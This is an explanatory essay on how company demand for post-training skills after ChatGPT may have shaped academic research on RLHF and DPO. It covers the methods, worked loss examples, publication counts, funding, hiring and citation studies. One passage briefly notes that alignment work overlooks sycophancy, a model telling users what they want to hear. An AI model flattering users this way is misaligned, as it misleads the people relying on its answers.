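# How companies' demand for post-training skills reached academic alignment research: hiring, internships, compute grants and start-ups

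## What companies needed after ChatGPT and what universities began to study

Post-training is everything a developer does to a language model after its initial training on text to make it follow instructions and behave as intended. The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people prefer. These methods mattered to only a few laboratories until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after which every company that wanted a chatbot needed them.

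University researchers began publishing heavily on the same methods at about the same time. They usually present the work as alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend. Meanwhile, companies hired these researchers, gave them computing time and took their students as interns, and some of the academics founded companies. Did commercial demand change what academics chose to study, or reward a choice they would have made anyway?

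### From autocomplete to chatbot

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across trillions of words of text. Developers call the result a base model. It continues text rather than answering questions. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models respond to the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, an open model that has gone through post-training, gives two sentences about Bush and stops.

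For a few years, the standard way to turn a pretrained language model into an assistant was the recipe OpenAI published in 2022 for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor. It starts with instruction tuning. People write prompts together with good answers, about 10,000 of them for InstructGPT, and the developer trains the model to reproduce the answers. The model can then respond to a question, but because it was trained only on good answers, it hasn't learned what makes one answer better than another.

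That information comes from preference pairs, in which the model produces two answers to one prompt and a person picks the better one. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer talks about the Apollo program and a successful lunar landing, and the other talks about people who built a special rocket. Almost anyone could choose the second answer, though few people could write a formula for why it is better.

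The developer then fits a reward model to the pairs. This is a second network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. The scores should predict people's choices:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of winning. If one answer leads by two points, its chance rises to 88%.

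The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores. The developer subtracts a penalty from the score when the model drifts from the instruction-tuned version. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce answers that score well but that people dislike, because the reward model only approximates human judgment.

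In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University found a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO). The penalized objective in the last step has an exact solution: the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this step and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Turn that equation around and the reward becomes $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the new model makes the answer than the old one did, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The extra term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt. So the language model's own probabilities can take the place of the reward model, and training needs only this loss:

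$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The symbols $x$, $y_w$, $y_l$ and $\sigma$ are defined as before. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the answer $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the model made at the start of training. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the first probability divided by the second. The positive number $\beta$ sets how closely training keeps the model to that copy. Logarithms are natural. Training changes $\theta$ to minimize the average loss over all the pairs.

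Suppose the frozen copy gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.20. Real answers are long and have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter. At the start the model and the copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. After some training the model gives the preferred answer 0.20 and the rejected one 0.10. The ratios are then 2 and 0.5, and their logarithms are 0.693 and −0.693. With $\beta = 0.5$ the bracket equals 0.693, $\sigma(0.693)$ is two thirds, and the loss falls to 0.405. If the model had instead given the preferred answer 0.05 and the rejected one 0.40, the loss would have risen to 1.099.

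DPO uses no reward model or reinforcement learning. Lambert, who used it to build several open models, says it is far simpler and cheaper than the full recipe and achieves 80% or more of the final performance. A doctoral student with an open model, a public set of preference pairs and a few processors could work on it.

### A product skill with an alignment name

Few people had done this kind of work before ChatGPT. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces the method from a 2017 paper on game playing and robotics, through the 2018 essay "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling", to OpenAI's work on summaries in 2020 and InstructGPT in 2022. AI companies adopted the method early. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) dates the start of much of the language-model work to between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. So when other firms wanted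 chatbots in 2023, most people with practical experience probably already worked for a competitor.

The formulas are easier to copy than the rest of the work, which includes writing instructions for the people who compare answers, noticing when the reward model has learned to favor the wrong thing, and deciding when to stop. The methods also kept changing. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million instruction examples, where InstructGPT had used ten thousand. It also added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. In Lambert's rough chronology, developers worked on reproducing the basics of RLHF in 2023, on DPO and longer recipes in 2024, and on RLVR in 2025. By 2026, he describes human preferences as no longer the industry's main focus. Companies therefore needed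 people who could keep up with new methods as well as run existing ones.

This work is called alignment, even when the buyer wants a usable product, partly because of where it came from. The 2018 essay described a problem: people often cannot write down the objective they want an AI system to pursue, though they can judge its behavior. Safety researchers worried about powerful systems have this problem, and so do product managers whose chatbots ramble. Both can use the same loss function with different preference pairs. Training produces a safer model if people prefer answers that decline to explain how to make a nerve agent, and one that sells better if they prefer shorter answers with clear formatting.

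Definitions of alignment usually describe the techniques and leave out the motive for using them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment as post-training interventions, namely fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback. It credits applied alignment research with helping to bring the research and products of OpenAI and Anthropic to prominence. Aligning a model and satisfying customers can also conflict. The paper criticizes alignment work for overlooking sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but a customer may well prefer a flattering answer.

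### How large the surge was, and when it came

Several groups have counted papers. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, used a language model to identify papers about language models at 77 computer science conferences. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a similar method to find AI safety papers at ten conferences. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), which sorts AI preprints by their authors' employers, provides a baseline.

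| Papers counted | Earlier year | Later year | Growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On language models, 77 conferences | 2,027 (2022) | 7,109 (2024) | 3.5× | Xia and colleagues |
| On AI safety, ten conferences | 34 (2020) | 1,282 (2025) | 38× | Silva |
| On reinforcement learning, five conferences | about 138 (2017) | about 1,202 (2025) | 8.7× | Khanbayov and Kurban |
| On any topic, the same five conferences | 2,445 (2017) | 19,800 (2025) | 8.1× | Khanbayov and Kurban |
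| AI preprints by academics only | 5,241 (2021) | 18,335 (2025) | 3.5× | *Structural shifts* |

These rows show fairly well when the wider surge happened, but none of them separates out university papers on preference alignment, the research on fitting models to human preferences by RLHF or simpler methods. In the figures of Xia and colleagues, growth in language-model papers slowed to 44% in 2021 and 27% in 2022, then jumped to 90% in 2023 and was 84% in 2024.

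The number of safety papers rose a little later. Silva counts 160 in 2023 (1.5% of accepted papers), 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Researchers write papers months before conferences accept them, so the rise in 2024 suggests that many changed topic in 2023. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), fits that reading. It draws on a much larger body of articles and found an especially big jump in safety research in 2023, though the field started so small that it remained a tiny part of AI research.

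Universities wrote much of the new work. According to Xia and colleagues, Google ranked first or second for language-model papers from 2019 to 2023, but by 2024 Tsinghua, Nanyang Technological University and other Asian universities were leading. On ETO's *ai safety* page, which covers 2019 to 2024, Carnegie Mellon University has the most articles of any organization, with 646, followed by Tsinghua with 588. Strauss and colleagues found 795 safety and reliability papers from six American universities and 383 from five companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for theirs than any of the universities did.

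The evidence on preference alignment itself is thinner. Silva puts 398 papers over six years in a class called "alignment training". That is probably an undercount, because a paper counted as safety only if safety was at least as important to it as any other goal. A paper that presented a new version of DPO as a plain improvement in performance would have been classified as general machine learning. The definition of safety matters a lot. Of 1,882 papers that an earlier classification of overlapping conferences had labeled as safety, Silva's screening labeled just 27% as safety.

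Other evidence points the same way but doesn't give a total. Gehrmann found a steep rise in publications on Google Scholar containing "reward model", while those mentioning "evaluation metric" declined in 2024. The topic also reached researchers who had no commercial chatbot. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes theoretical results from 2023 on how much preference data a learner needs, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) cites articles on the subject in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* and *Operations Research*.

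Khanbayov and Kurban draw the most direct link between RLHF and a rise in academic output. They observe that the number of reinforcement learning papers grew faster in 2024 and 2025, and call this "consistent with the hypothesis" that alignment and reasoning research, through RLHF and related methods, set off a second wave. The link is weak because the conferences they studied grew almost as fast as the topic did, so reinforcement learning's share of papers rose only from 5.6% in 2017 to 6.1% in 2025. They also describe the topic's growth as smooth, with no identifiable turning point, in contrast to the sudden rise of language models. Their keywords could easily miss papers on DPO, which appeals to researchers because it avoids reinforcement learning.

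*Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the preprints that Hugging Face users upvoted, about 2–3% of all arXiv preprints. In mid-2024, RLHF appeared in about a quarter of the reinforcement learning papers. By early 2025, GRPO, an algorithm that researchers mostly used to train reasoning, appeared in about 65%, and RLVR was rising too. If ordinary papers followed the popular ones, a good part of the late acceleration came from training on checkable answers and had little to do with human preferences.

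Counts like these cannot measure companies' influence on research, because even a complete count would list only what people wrote, not what they would have written without that influence. The available data are also limited. Khanbayov and Kurban recorded no affiliations, and *Structural shifts* could not place 16,462 of its 44,832 papers from 2025. Classifiers that read titles and abstracts cannot distinguish a researcher who changed fields from one who kept the old project and rewrote the introduction.

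### Four channels and one imagined student

Company demand could influence what academics study in four ways. Hiring makes some skills worth more than others to students who will soon need a job. Internships and joint papers have students and professors work on problems that a company has picked. Compute grants, meaning processor time, hardware or model access given free or below cost, make some experiments affordable but not others. Academics who found start-ups gain customers, whose needs may influence their university research.

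A hypothetical PhD student, Ana, begins in 2021 by training robot arms with reinforcement learning. In the summer of 2023 she leaves robotics and writes a paper on a variant of DPO. A company takes her as an intern in 2024, gives her group some computing time, and hires her in 2025.

Perhaps Ana switched because older students told her that companies were looking for people who knew RLHF, and without that news she would still be teaching a robot arm to fold towels. This would be steering, where a channel causes a researcher to take up a topic they would otherwise have left alone. It would be selection if she had planned since 2021 to move from robots to language, because human judgment interested her, and the company found her when it looked for people who had written such papers. ChatGPT would be a common cause if Ana spent December 2022 talking to it and lost interest in robots, while an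 executive she had never met spent the month the same way and set up a post-training team.

Ana's CV is identical under all three explanations, and she adds the same paper to the same year's count. More than one explanation can also apply. ChatGPT may have given her the topic and the company may then have selected her for it, or the internship may have moved her from the question she had chosen to one the company preferred. Selection can also enlarge a literature without changing anyone's mind, if donated processor time lets Ana write four papers on DPO instead of one. To tell the explanations apart, one would need to know when she chose her topic, what she had heard about jobs by then, and what similar students did when no company contacted them.

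## The view that company demand steered academic research

The case for steering starts with the resources that AI research requires. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued in *Science* in 2023 that companies had come to dominate these resources, and that this was giving companies more influence over academic publishing, the leading models and the benchmarks, which are the standard tests researchers use to compare models. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a notice from the MIT group where two of them worked, lists the resources as computing power, large datasets and highly skilled people.

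Nearly all of their figures predate ChatGPT. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?* repeats many of them for policymakers. Companies hired nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. In the life sciences, companies hired 30% to 40% of new PhDs. In image recognition, company models in 2021 were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. Canada's national computing platform could meet only a fifth of academics' demand for the processors that AI needs. The gap in models has lasted. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an estimate that 90% of notable models in 2024 came from industry.

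A shortage could change what academics study because much of the know-how in AI exists only in the heads of the people who run the experiments, so academics who want it must hire those people or work with them. Benchmarks also influence what academics study. Across 20 benchmarks, companies, alone or with universities, had the leading model 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% in 2022. Ahmed told Eastwood in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* (2023) that if industry's benchmarks win, postdoctoral researchers are more likely to follow industry "instead of thinking about things differently". In the same article, Thompson contrasts AI with medicine, where universities can look for new drug targets cheaply and companies pay for the clinical trials. AI work is harder to split this way because each new version of ChatGPT builds on the whole existing model.

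This evidence shows that academics depend on companies for some kinds of work, but not how they respond to that dependence. A professor who can't afford a large model might follow the companies' priorities, turn to mathematics, or audit other people's models. Lack of money could explain some of the interest in DPO, which is cheap to work on. In that case, a shortage of compute would have pushed academics toward preference alignment even if no company had wanted the results. The MIT project behind these articles takes grants from Accenture, Microsoft and IBM, but its members still criticized industry.

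### What company funding goes with

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined funding more directly. It used funding acknowledgments from Scopus, a database of publications, for 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences, published between 1998 and 2022. One person classified the funders with about ten papers or more. These funders made up 5% of the names but 74% of the funding credits. Software then searched the remaining names for 216 known companies.

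The method undercounts company support because authors forget to thank funders and may not mention free processor time or access to a model. It also leaves out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because the copy of Scopus used did not include it. Company funding appeared on 0.6% of papers in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022 it appeared on an average of 10% of papers, while funding from public agencies and nonprofits appeared on 51%.

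| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| From other funders only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

Company-funded papers clearly attract more citations, but the best-known figures are less useful because they apply a different citation threshold to each group. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers had high impact, against 4% of papers with other funders and 2% of those with none. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The company-funded group's h5-index of 570 means that 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each, so a company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while one with another funder needed 893. The medians are a fairer comparison. Funding type accounts for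 under 2% of the variation in citations, which is the square of the 0.133 correlation that Gnewuch and Ruas find, rather than the 13.3% they state.

One study calls company-funded research insular, meaning that its authors mostly cite one another. The study took the share of this research's citations that go to company-funded papers and subtracted the average share across three groups: authors funded by companies, authors with other funders, and authors with none. The difference was 2 percentage points, but the other two groups favored their own papers even more.

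Which subfields companies funded matters for preference alignment, and they leaned only slightly toward natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. It had 31% of the company-funded papers, while the two conferences devoted to language published about 28% of all the papers. Computer vision had 27% of the company-funded papers. The data stop in 2022, before most of the companies were looking for people who knew RLHF.

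### Has AI research narrowed?

If companies were drawing academics toward a few commercial topics, AI research should have become less varied. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) sorted AI preprints into topics and measured how evenly the papers were spread and how far apart the topics were. On most of its measures, diversity rose after 2012 and stagnated from about 2017. Research with company authors was less varied than the rest. The organizations with the least varied research included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, which were among the universities that co-wrote papers with companies most often. The estimates for single institutions are rough.

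Papers with a company author also received about 2.5 times as many citations as comparable papers from the same year. Controlling for topic reduced this only to about 2.1 times, so companies' choice of popular subjects explains little of their lead. Klinger and colleagues think this attention could pull other researchers toward companies' interests. But they call their analysis descriptive and say that causal evidence would require tracking whether researchers and institutions change topics after working with companies.

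Newer evidence supports the claim that research narrowed, but suggests the narrowing began too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the words and technical terms in pairs of computer science papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers grew more alike at a nearly steady rate, which slowed slightly after 2021. Some of the increase may come from AI's growing share of computer science, which makes two papers picked at random more likely to both be about AI, even if AI research is as varied as ever.

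Khanbayov and Kurban found a similar concentration at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The five biggest topics took a growing share of its papers, while older specialties such as grammatical error correction leveled off or shrank. So researchers there did give up some older work, but perhaps because language models had become good at those tasks.

A related argument is that academics have started to work the way companies do. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, compared about 9,250 papers and the code released with them. Purely academic teams wrote almost 80% of the papers and still worked differently from companies. They took 23.2% of their preprints to full publication, against 14.3% for mixed teams and 4.7% for purely industrial ones, and their code was simpler and less carefully presented. Mixed teams chose topics similar to those of companies. Houssard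 describes this as "asymmetrical convergence", a sociologists' term for practices growing closer in a way that mostly benefits industry. But the study compares different teams and doesn't follow the same people over time, so mixed teams may have attracted academics who already shared companies' interests.

### The argument applied to preference alignment

These works are about AI research as a whole, or about technology research more widely. Applied to preference alignment, their reasoning runs like this:

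1. Companies control much of the computing power, data and expertise that AI researchers need.
2. Companies share these resources, and offer jobs and money, mainly where research is useful to them.
3. Many academics choose topics partly to obtain those resources and rewards.
4. After ChatGPT, companies wanted post-training research and people who could do it.
5. Academics who took up preference alignment knew about this demand, or had met it through one of the four channels, before they chose the topic.

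Therefore, company demand caused a substantial part of the growth in academic work on preference alignment.

Premises 1 to 3 concern AI research in general, and only 4 and 5 concern preference alignment. There is good evidence that companies control the resources and that they wanted post-training skills after ChatGPT. There is much less evidence that academics choose topics to please companies. None of these studies recorded when researchers chose their topics or what they knew at the time.

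The closest evidence comes from Strauss and colleagues, who found that companies' own safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while work on bias declined. They blame commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicize the harms of a product it is selling. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes this as an early sign that the focus of safety research is shifting, but the pattern is in companies' papers, so it is weak evidence about professors' research.

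Universities shared one of the gaps in company research. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of academic papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use. Academics may have been following the companies, but Strauss and colleagues point out that research on AI products in use needs records of how people use them, which companies keep to themselves. If the lack of records explains the gap, a company could push academics toward training methods without asking for anything, by releasing open models and withholding usage data.

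### Influence without changing minds

The figures above could all be correct even if companies changed no one's topic. Companies prefer to fund productive people in promising fields, who would attract more citations anyway and would often be working on subjects that companies care about. Controlling for topic, as Klinger and colleagues did, doesn't remove this problem, because two people working on the same topic can differ in ability, reputation and access to computers.

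In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) reply that selection alone can change a field. In what they call industrial selection, a company funds only the scientists whose approach suits it and otherwise leaves them alone. Funding leads to publications, which lead to promotion, so the approach spreads even if nobody changes their mind.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 10% of professors work on preference alignment, and company money lets each of them train three future professors while every other professor trains one. If students keep their advisers' topics, a share $p$ becomes $3p/(1+2p)$ in the next generation. Over three generations, the share grows from 10% to 25%, then 50%, then 75%.

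This account fits research on tobacco well, where companies resisted the evidence for decades. It fits preference alignment less well, because the surge took about two years, less time than a PhD. In that time, funded professors could publish more but could hardly train their successors. Companies would be steering research if other academics saw who was getting the money and changed topics to join them.

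The motives also differ, since tobacco companies wanted to delay findings that would hurt sales and AI companies wanted post-training research to succeed. The likely harm from AI companies' influence is that academics didn't do other research, which is harder to see than a biased result.

Researchers who study social media have run into the same difficulty. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found industry ties in 49% of the research it examined. These ties were unusually common in work on how people share misinformation and sparse in work on how the platforms operate. Companies may have drawn researchers' attention away from their products, or they may have funded people who were already studying users. The paper acknowledges that it cannot definitively show that funding redirected attention.

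### What steering predicts

The evidence that would separate steering from selection and from a common cause differs by channel.

| Channel | Would count for steering | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Students hear that employers want RLHF experience and then switch to it, and those who want company jobs switch most | Students had chosen the topic before employers asked for it, or those who want to stay in universities switched just as often |
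| Internships and joint papers | Researchers move toward a company's topics after they start working with it, and stay there in later papers without company authors | Their topics already matched the company's, or they return to their old topics afterward |
| Compute grants | Winners take up topics that the company favors, while applicants who narrowly missed out do not | Both groups pursue the same topics, and winners only run larger experiments |
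| Start-ups | Founders' university research moves toward their customers' needs after the company opens | The company sells what the laboratory had already developed, and the laboratory's topics stay the same |

According to Lambert, human preferences were no longer the industry's main focus by 2026. If company demand had drawn academics to the subject, those with the closest company ties should have been the first to leave it when that demand fell.

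## The view that academics had their own reasons to take up preference alignment

Academics might still have rushed into preference alignment if every AI company had stopped hiring researchers in December 2022. ChatGPT had just shown that it worked, the theory was unfinished, the experiments were cheap to run and the papers would attract citations. No single author makes this whole case. Its parts come from interviews, surveys of computing resources, a study of citations and the DPO paper itself, and much of the evidence concerns language research in general.

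### A demonstration that everyone saw

OpenAI had published its method for training InstructGPT before it released ChatGPT, but few people outside the field had seen what the method could do. Once ChatGPT was out, a statistician, a roboticist and a hiring manager could all try it in the same week and independently reach the same conclusion about the method.

If that is what happened, interest should have jumped across the whole field at once, and it did. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, made up 2% of accepted papers at eight conferences in 2022, 10% in 2023 and 35% in 2024. Khanbayov and Kurban found language models among the ten most common topics at every conference they studied, including CVPR, a computer vision conference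 that had no papers on large language models before 2020.

The timing is consistent with academics and companies responding to the same cause. But companies' demand for researchers jumped at the same time, so the timing is also consistent with companies steering academic research. These counts also include every kind of work on language models, and preference alignment is a small part of that work.

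### Old theory, new questions

Some academics could start on preference alignment with tools they already knew. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns two reward scores into a predicted choice. Computer scientists had also studied "dueling bandits", problems in which a learner tries two options and finds out only which one won.

DPO gave academics more to explain. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved that replacing the reward model with the language model's own probabilities loses nothing in principle. Two reward functions predict the same choices and have the same best model if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Under mild assumptions, every such family of reward functions includes one that DPO can represent.

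The theorem doesn't settle what happens during training. In the earlier worked example, the loss fell to 0.405 when the preferred answer's probability rose from 0.10 to 0.20 and the rejected one's fell from 0.20 to 0.10. Suppose training had instead cut the preferred answer to 0.08 and the rejected one to 0.04:

$$-\log \sigma\left(0.5 \log \frac{0.08}{0.10} - 0.5 \log \frac{0.04}{0.20}\right) = -\log \sigma(0.693) = 0.405$$

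The loss is exactly as low as before, but the model is now less likely to give the answer people preferred. The lost probability has gone to answers nobody compared. Theorists can study this problem mathematically, without running experiments.

Rafailov and colleagues listed further questions, including how DPO models handle unfamiliar prompts and whether too much training on preferences makes them worse. A small group could study both on small models. Rafailov and colleagues also asked whether DPO would work on models far larger than the 6-billion-parameter ones they had tried, which a small group could not easily test.

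### What a university could still afford

Academics were short of computing power well before companies went looking for post-training skills. For *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023) surveyed 312 natural language processing researchers in July 2021, sixteen months before ChatGPT was released. Of those who reported their resources, 62% had fewer than eight GPUs, the processors used to train models, and about 2% had the thousand or more needed to train the largest models. In the previous year, 57% of respondents had been unable to run an experiment important to one of their projects. Lee and colleagues conclude that many researchers could only fine-tune models others had trained.

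Academics still had little computing power in 2024. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a survey from that year in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The accepted papers that Hao and colleagues examined also used a median of four GPUs. Papers on pre-training, the initial training on text, used significantly more GPUs than papers on post-training.

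Cost explains why academics avoided pre-training, the subject of only 13% of the papers in Hao and colleagues' study. It doesn't explain so well why they chose preference alignment. Another 36% of the papers were classed as post-training, a category that includes adapting a model to medicine or law, and 49% as inference, meaning work on how finished models run and behave. A laboratory with little money could also study prompts, measure bias or build a test for chatbots. Something besides cost, perhaps the theory or the prospect of citations, must have led academics to preference alignment.

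The shortage of computing power wasn't limited to universities. Lee and colleagues found no evidence that company researchers in general had significantly more of it than academics. A few respondents with very large computing resources accounted for most of the gap.

### Bandwagons and citations

The best evidence on motives comes from *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews of about an hour each with 26 language researchers, 69% of them academics. The interviews ran from November 2022 to May 2023, so ChatGPT came up often.

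Participants described a cycle in which someone publishes a method that works and others rush to apply it to every task they can find, which one participant called "following the bandwagon". Once the easy results run out, researchers turn to the method's flaws and costs, until a new method starts the cycle again. One participant compared the rush after BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with the rush in computer vision after AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier from the University of Toronto. In 2021, 47% of papers in the main archive of language research cited BERT.

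The field had rushed to take up new methods before, from a university as well as a company. But companies were also hiring deep learning researchers after AlexNet, so the precedent doesn't show what academics would have done without that demand.

Participants spoke frankly about the career rewards of preference alignment. Asked which of their own papers belonged to the rush, one joked that you could find them by sorting their Google Scholar page by citations. Others had done such work early in their careers in case riskier projects failed. Most considered it low-status, and a mid-career researcher who no longer wanted to "push numbers" was happy to leave that to graduate students. Shared software tools also drew researchers to popular methods by making them easier to try than unpopular ones.

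Many participants thought poorly of the work that followed ChatGPT, and several regarded the many papers on prompting as low-status work that exploited a known method. None of these comments were about RLHF. Preference alignment may have seemed more respectable because it involved mathematics, but that is a guess.

Researchers can also gain citations from a choice when no company is involved. In *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, Jurgens (2026) found that language papers at general machine learning conferences received about 75% more citations than similar papers at language conferences. Among papers by the same author, the difference was 118%, so it doesn't come from famous researchers choosing the more prestigious conferences.

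Researchers therefore had a reason to choose work that machine learning conferences would welcome, such as preference alignment. But Jurgens measured the citation reward for publishing at a given conference while holding the subject roughly constant, so his figures can't show that papers on preference alignment earned more citations than papers on translation, for example. He also makes no claim about why people published where they did. Companies may contribute to the reward too, since Gnewuch and Ruas found that papers with company funding attract more citations.

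The two surveys of computing resources offer no direct evidence on motives because neither asked people why they had chosen their topics. Lee and colleagues ran the first in 2021, and Hao and colleagues later surveyed 229 first authors.

### How DPO travelled from Stanford to the companies

DPO is the clearest case of an idea that moved from a university to companies. All six of its authors were at Stanford. They thank university programs, a graduate fellowship and the US Office of Naval Research for funding, and name no company as a funder. They presented DPO as a way to lower the barrier to training models on human preferences. In their test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

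Seven months later, DPO had been used to train a commercial model. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), from the French company Mistral, describes training Mixtral with instruction tuning and then DPO. It includes a leaderboard from December 2023 on which Mixtral ranked above every other model with downloadable weights. The next such model was Tulu 2, a 70-billion-parameter model that the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI had also trained with DPO. Researchers outside the companies had thus helped to show that the method worked at scale.

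Larger companies followed in 2024. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA applied DPO to a model more than fifty times the size of the largest in the Stanford experiments, then improved the model with three rounds of its own DPO variant. Meta tried both DPO and PPO for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta therefore benefited from the same low computing requirements that had suited a doctoral student. Its engineers also took steps to stop the probability of preferred answers from falling, the weakness shown in the worked example above.

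Companies have since changed DPO or done without it. For *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral used an online version, in which the model being trained writes two new answers to each prompt and a reward model ranks them. This worked significantly better than the original but brought back the reward model that DPO had removed. JetBrains, a software company, chose reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards over RLHF for its Mellum 2 model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could check the answer to every training prompt, so the company did not need a reward model, which might add errors.

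These reports come from companies that release their models' weights, and they don't show what OpenAI or Anthropic did. No company could have asked for experience with DPO before May 2023, so demand for that skill can't explain why DPO was invented. It could explain many of the later papers, because once Mistral and Meta were using DPO, a student who wanted to work there had a good reason to write about it.

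### Who decided what was affordable?

Supporters of the steering view can reply that companies created the conditions academics were responding to. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defense, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Spending on that scale put competitive pre-training out of universities' reach.

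Companies also made post-training cheaper by giving away models and data. Hao and colleagues found that the models researchers used most were from Meta's Llama family. Xia and colleagues suggest that open models helped universities overtake companies in the number of papers they published. Even the DPO experiments relied on 170,000 conversations that Anthropic had released, and on OpenAI's GPT-4 as a judge.

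This reply is right that companies influenced the choice, but the influence didn't come through hiring, internships, compute grants or start-ups, or depend on a shortage of people who knew RLHF. The affordability argument therefore still counts against the claim that demand for skills was necessary, though it is a poor argument that academics acted independently of companies.

Another objection is that people may leave out career plans when they explain their choices. Even someone who admits to seeking citations might be reluctant to say that pay influenced them. Gururaja and colleagues prepared questions about funding, computing and software, but not job prospects. They interviewed only people with at least three publications, which excluded most new students, for whom a company job might matter most.

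Academics' motives are also hard to separate from those of companies because so many professors have company ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) repeats a 2020 finding that a large majority of computer science faculty had worked for a big technology company or received money from one. Researchers also think funders can change a field. Participants told Gururaja and colleagues that benchmarks took over language research partly because DARPA, the US military's research agency, made good scores a condition of funding.

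DARPA is a public body, though, and governments fund more of this research than companies do. Hao and colleagues found that about 85% of foundation-model papers with an identifiable type of funder had government funding, and 29% had company funding. Few papers gave this information, so these shares are rough.

Universities can also discourage topics that interest companies. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants at leading companies described regular internal discussions of self-improving AI. Academics described more skepticism, and one warned that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". This gap should be smaller if academics simply followed the companies.

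### What this view predicts

If academics had their own reasons to take up preference alignment, tenured professors and students who never wanted a company job should have done so about as quickly as everyone else. When academics leave the topic should also not depend on whether companies are still hiring. The cycle that Gururaja and colleagues describe implies that papers on new versions of DPO would give way to papers on its failures once the easy improvements ran out.

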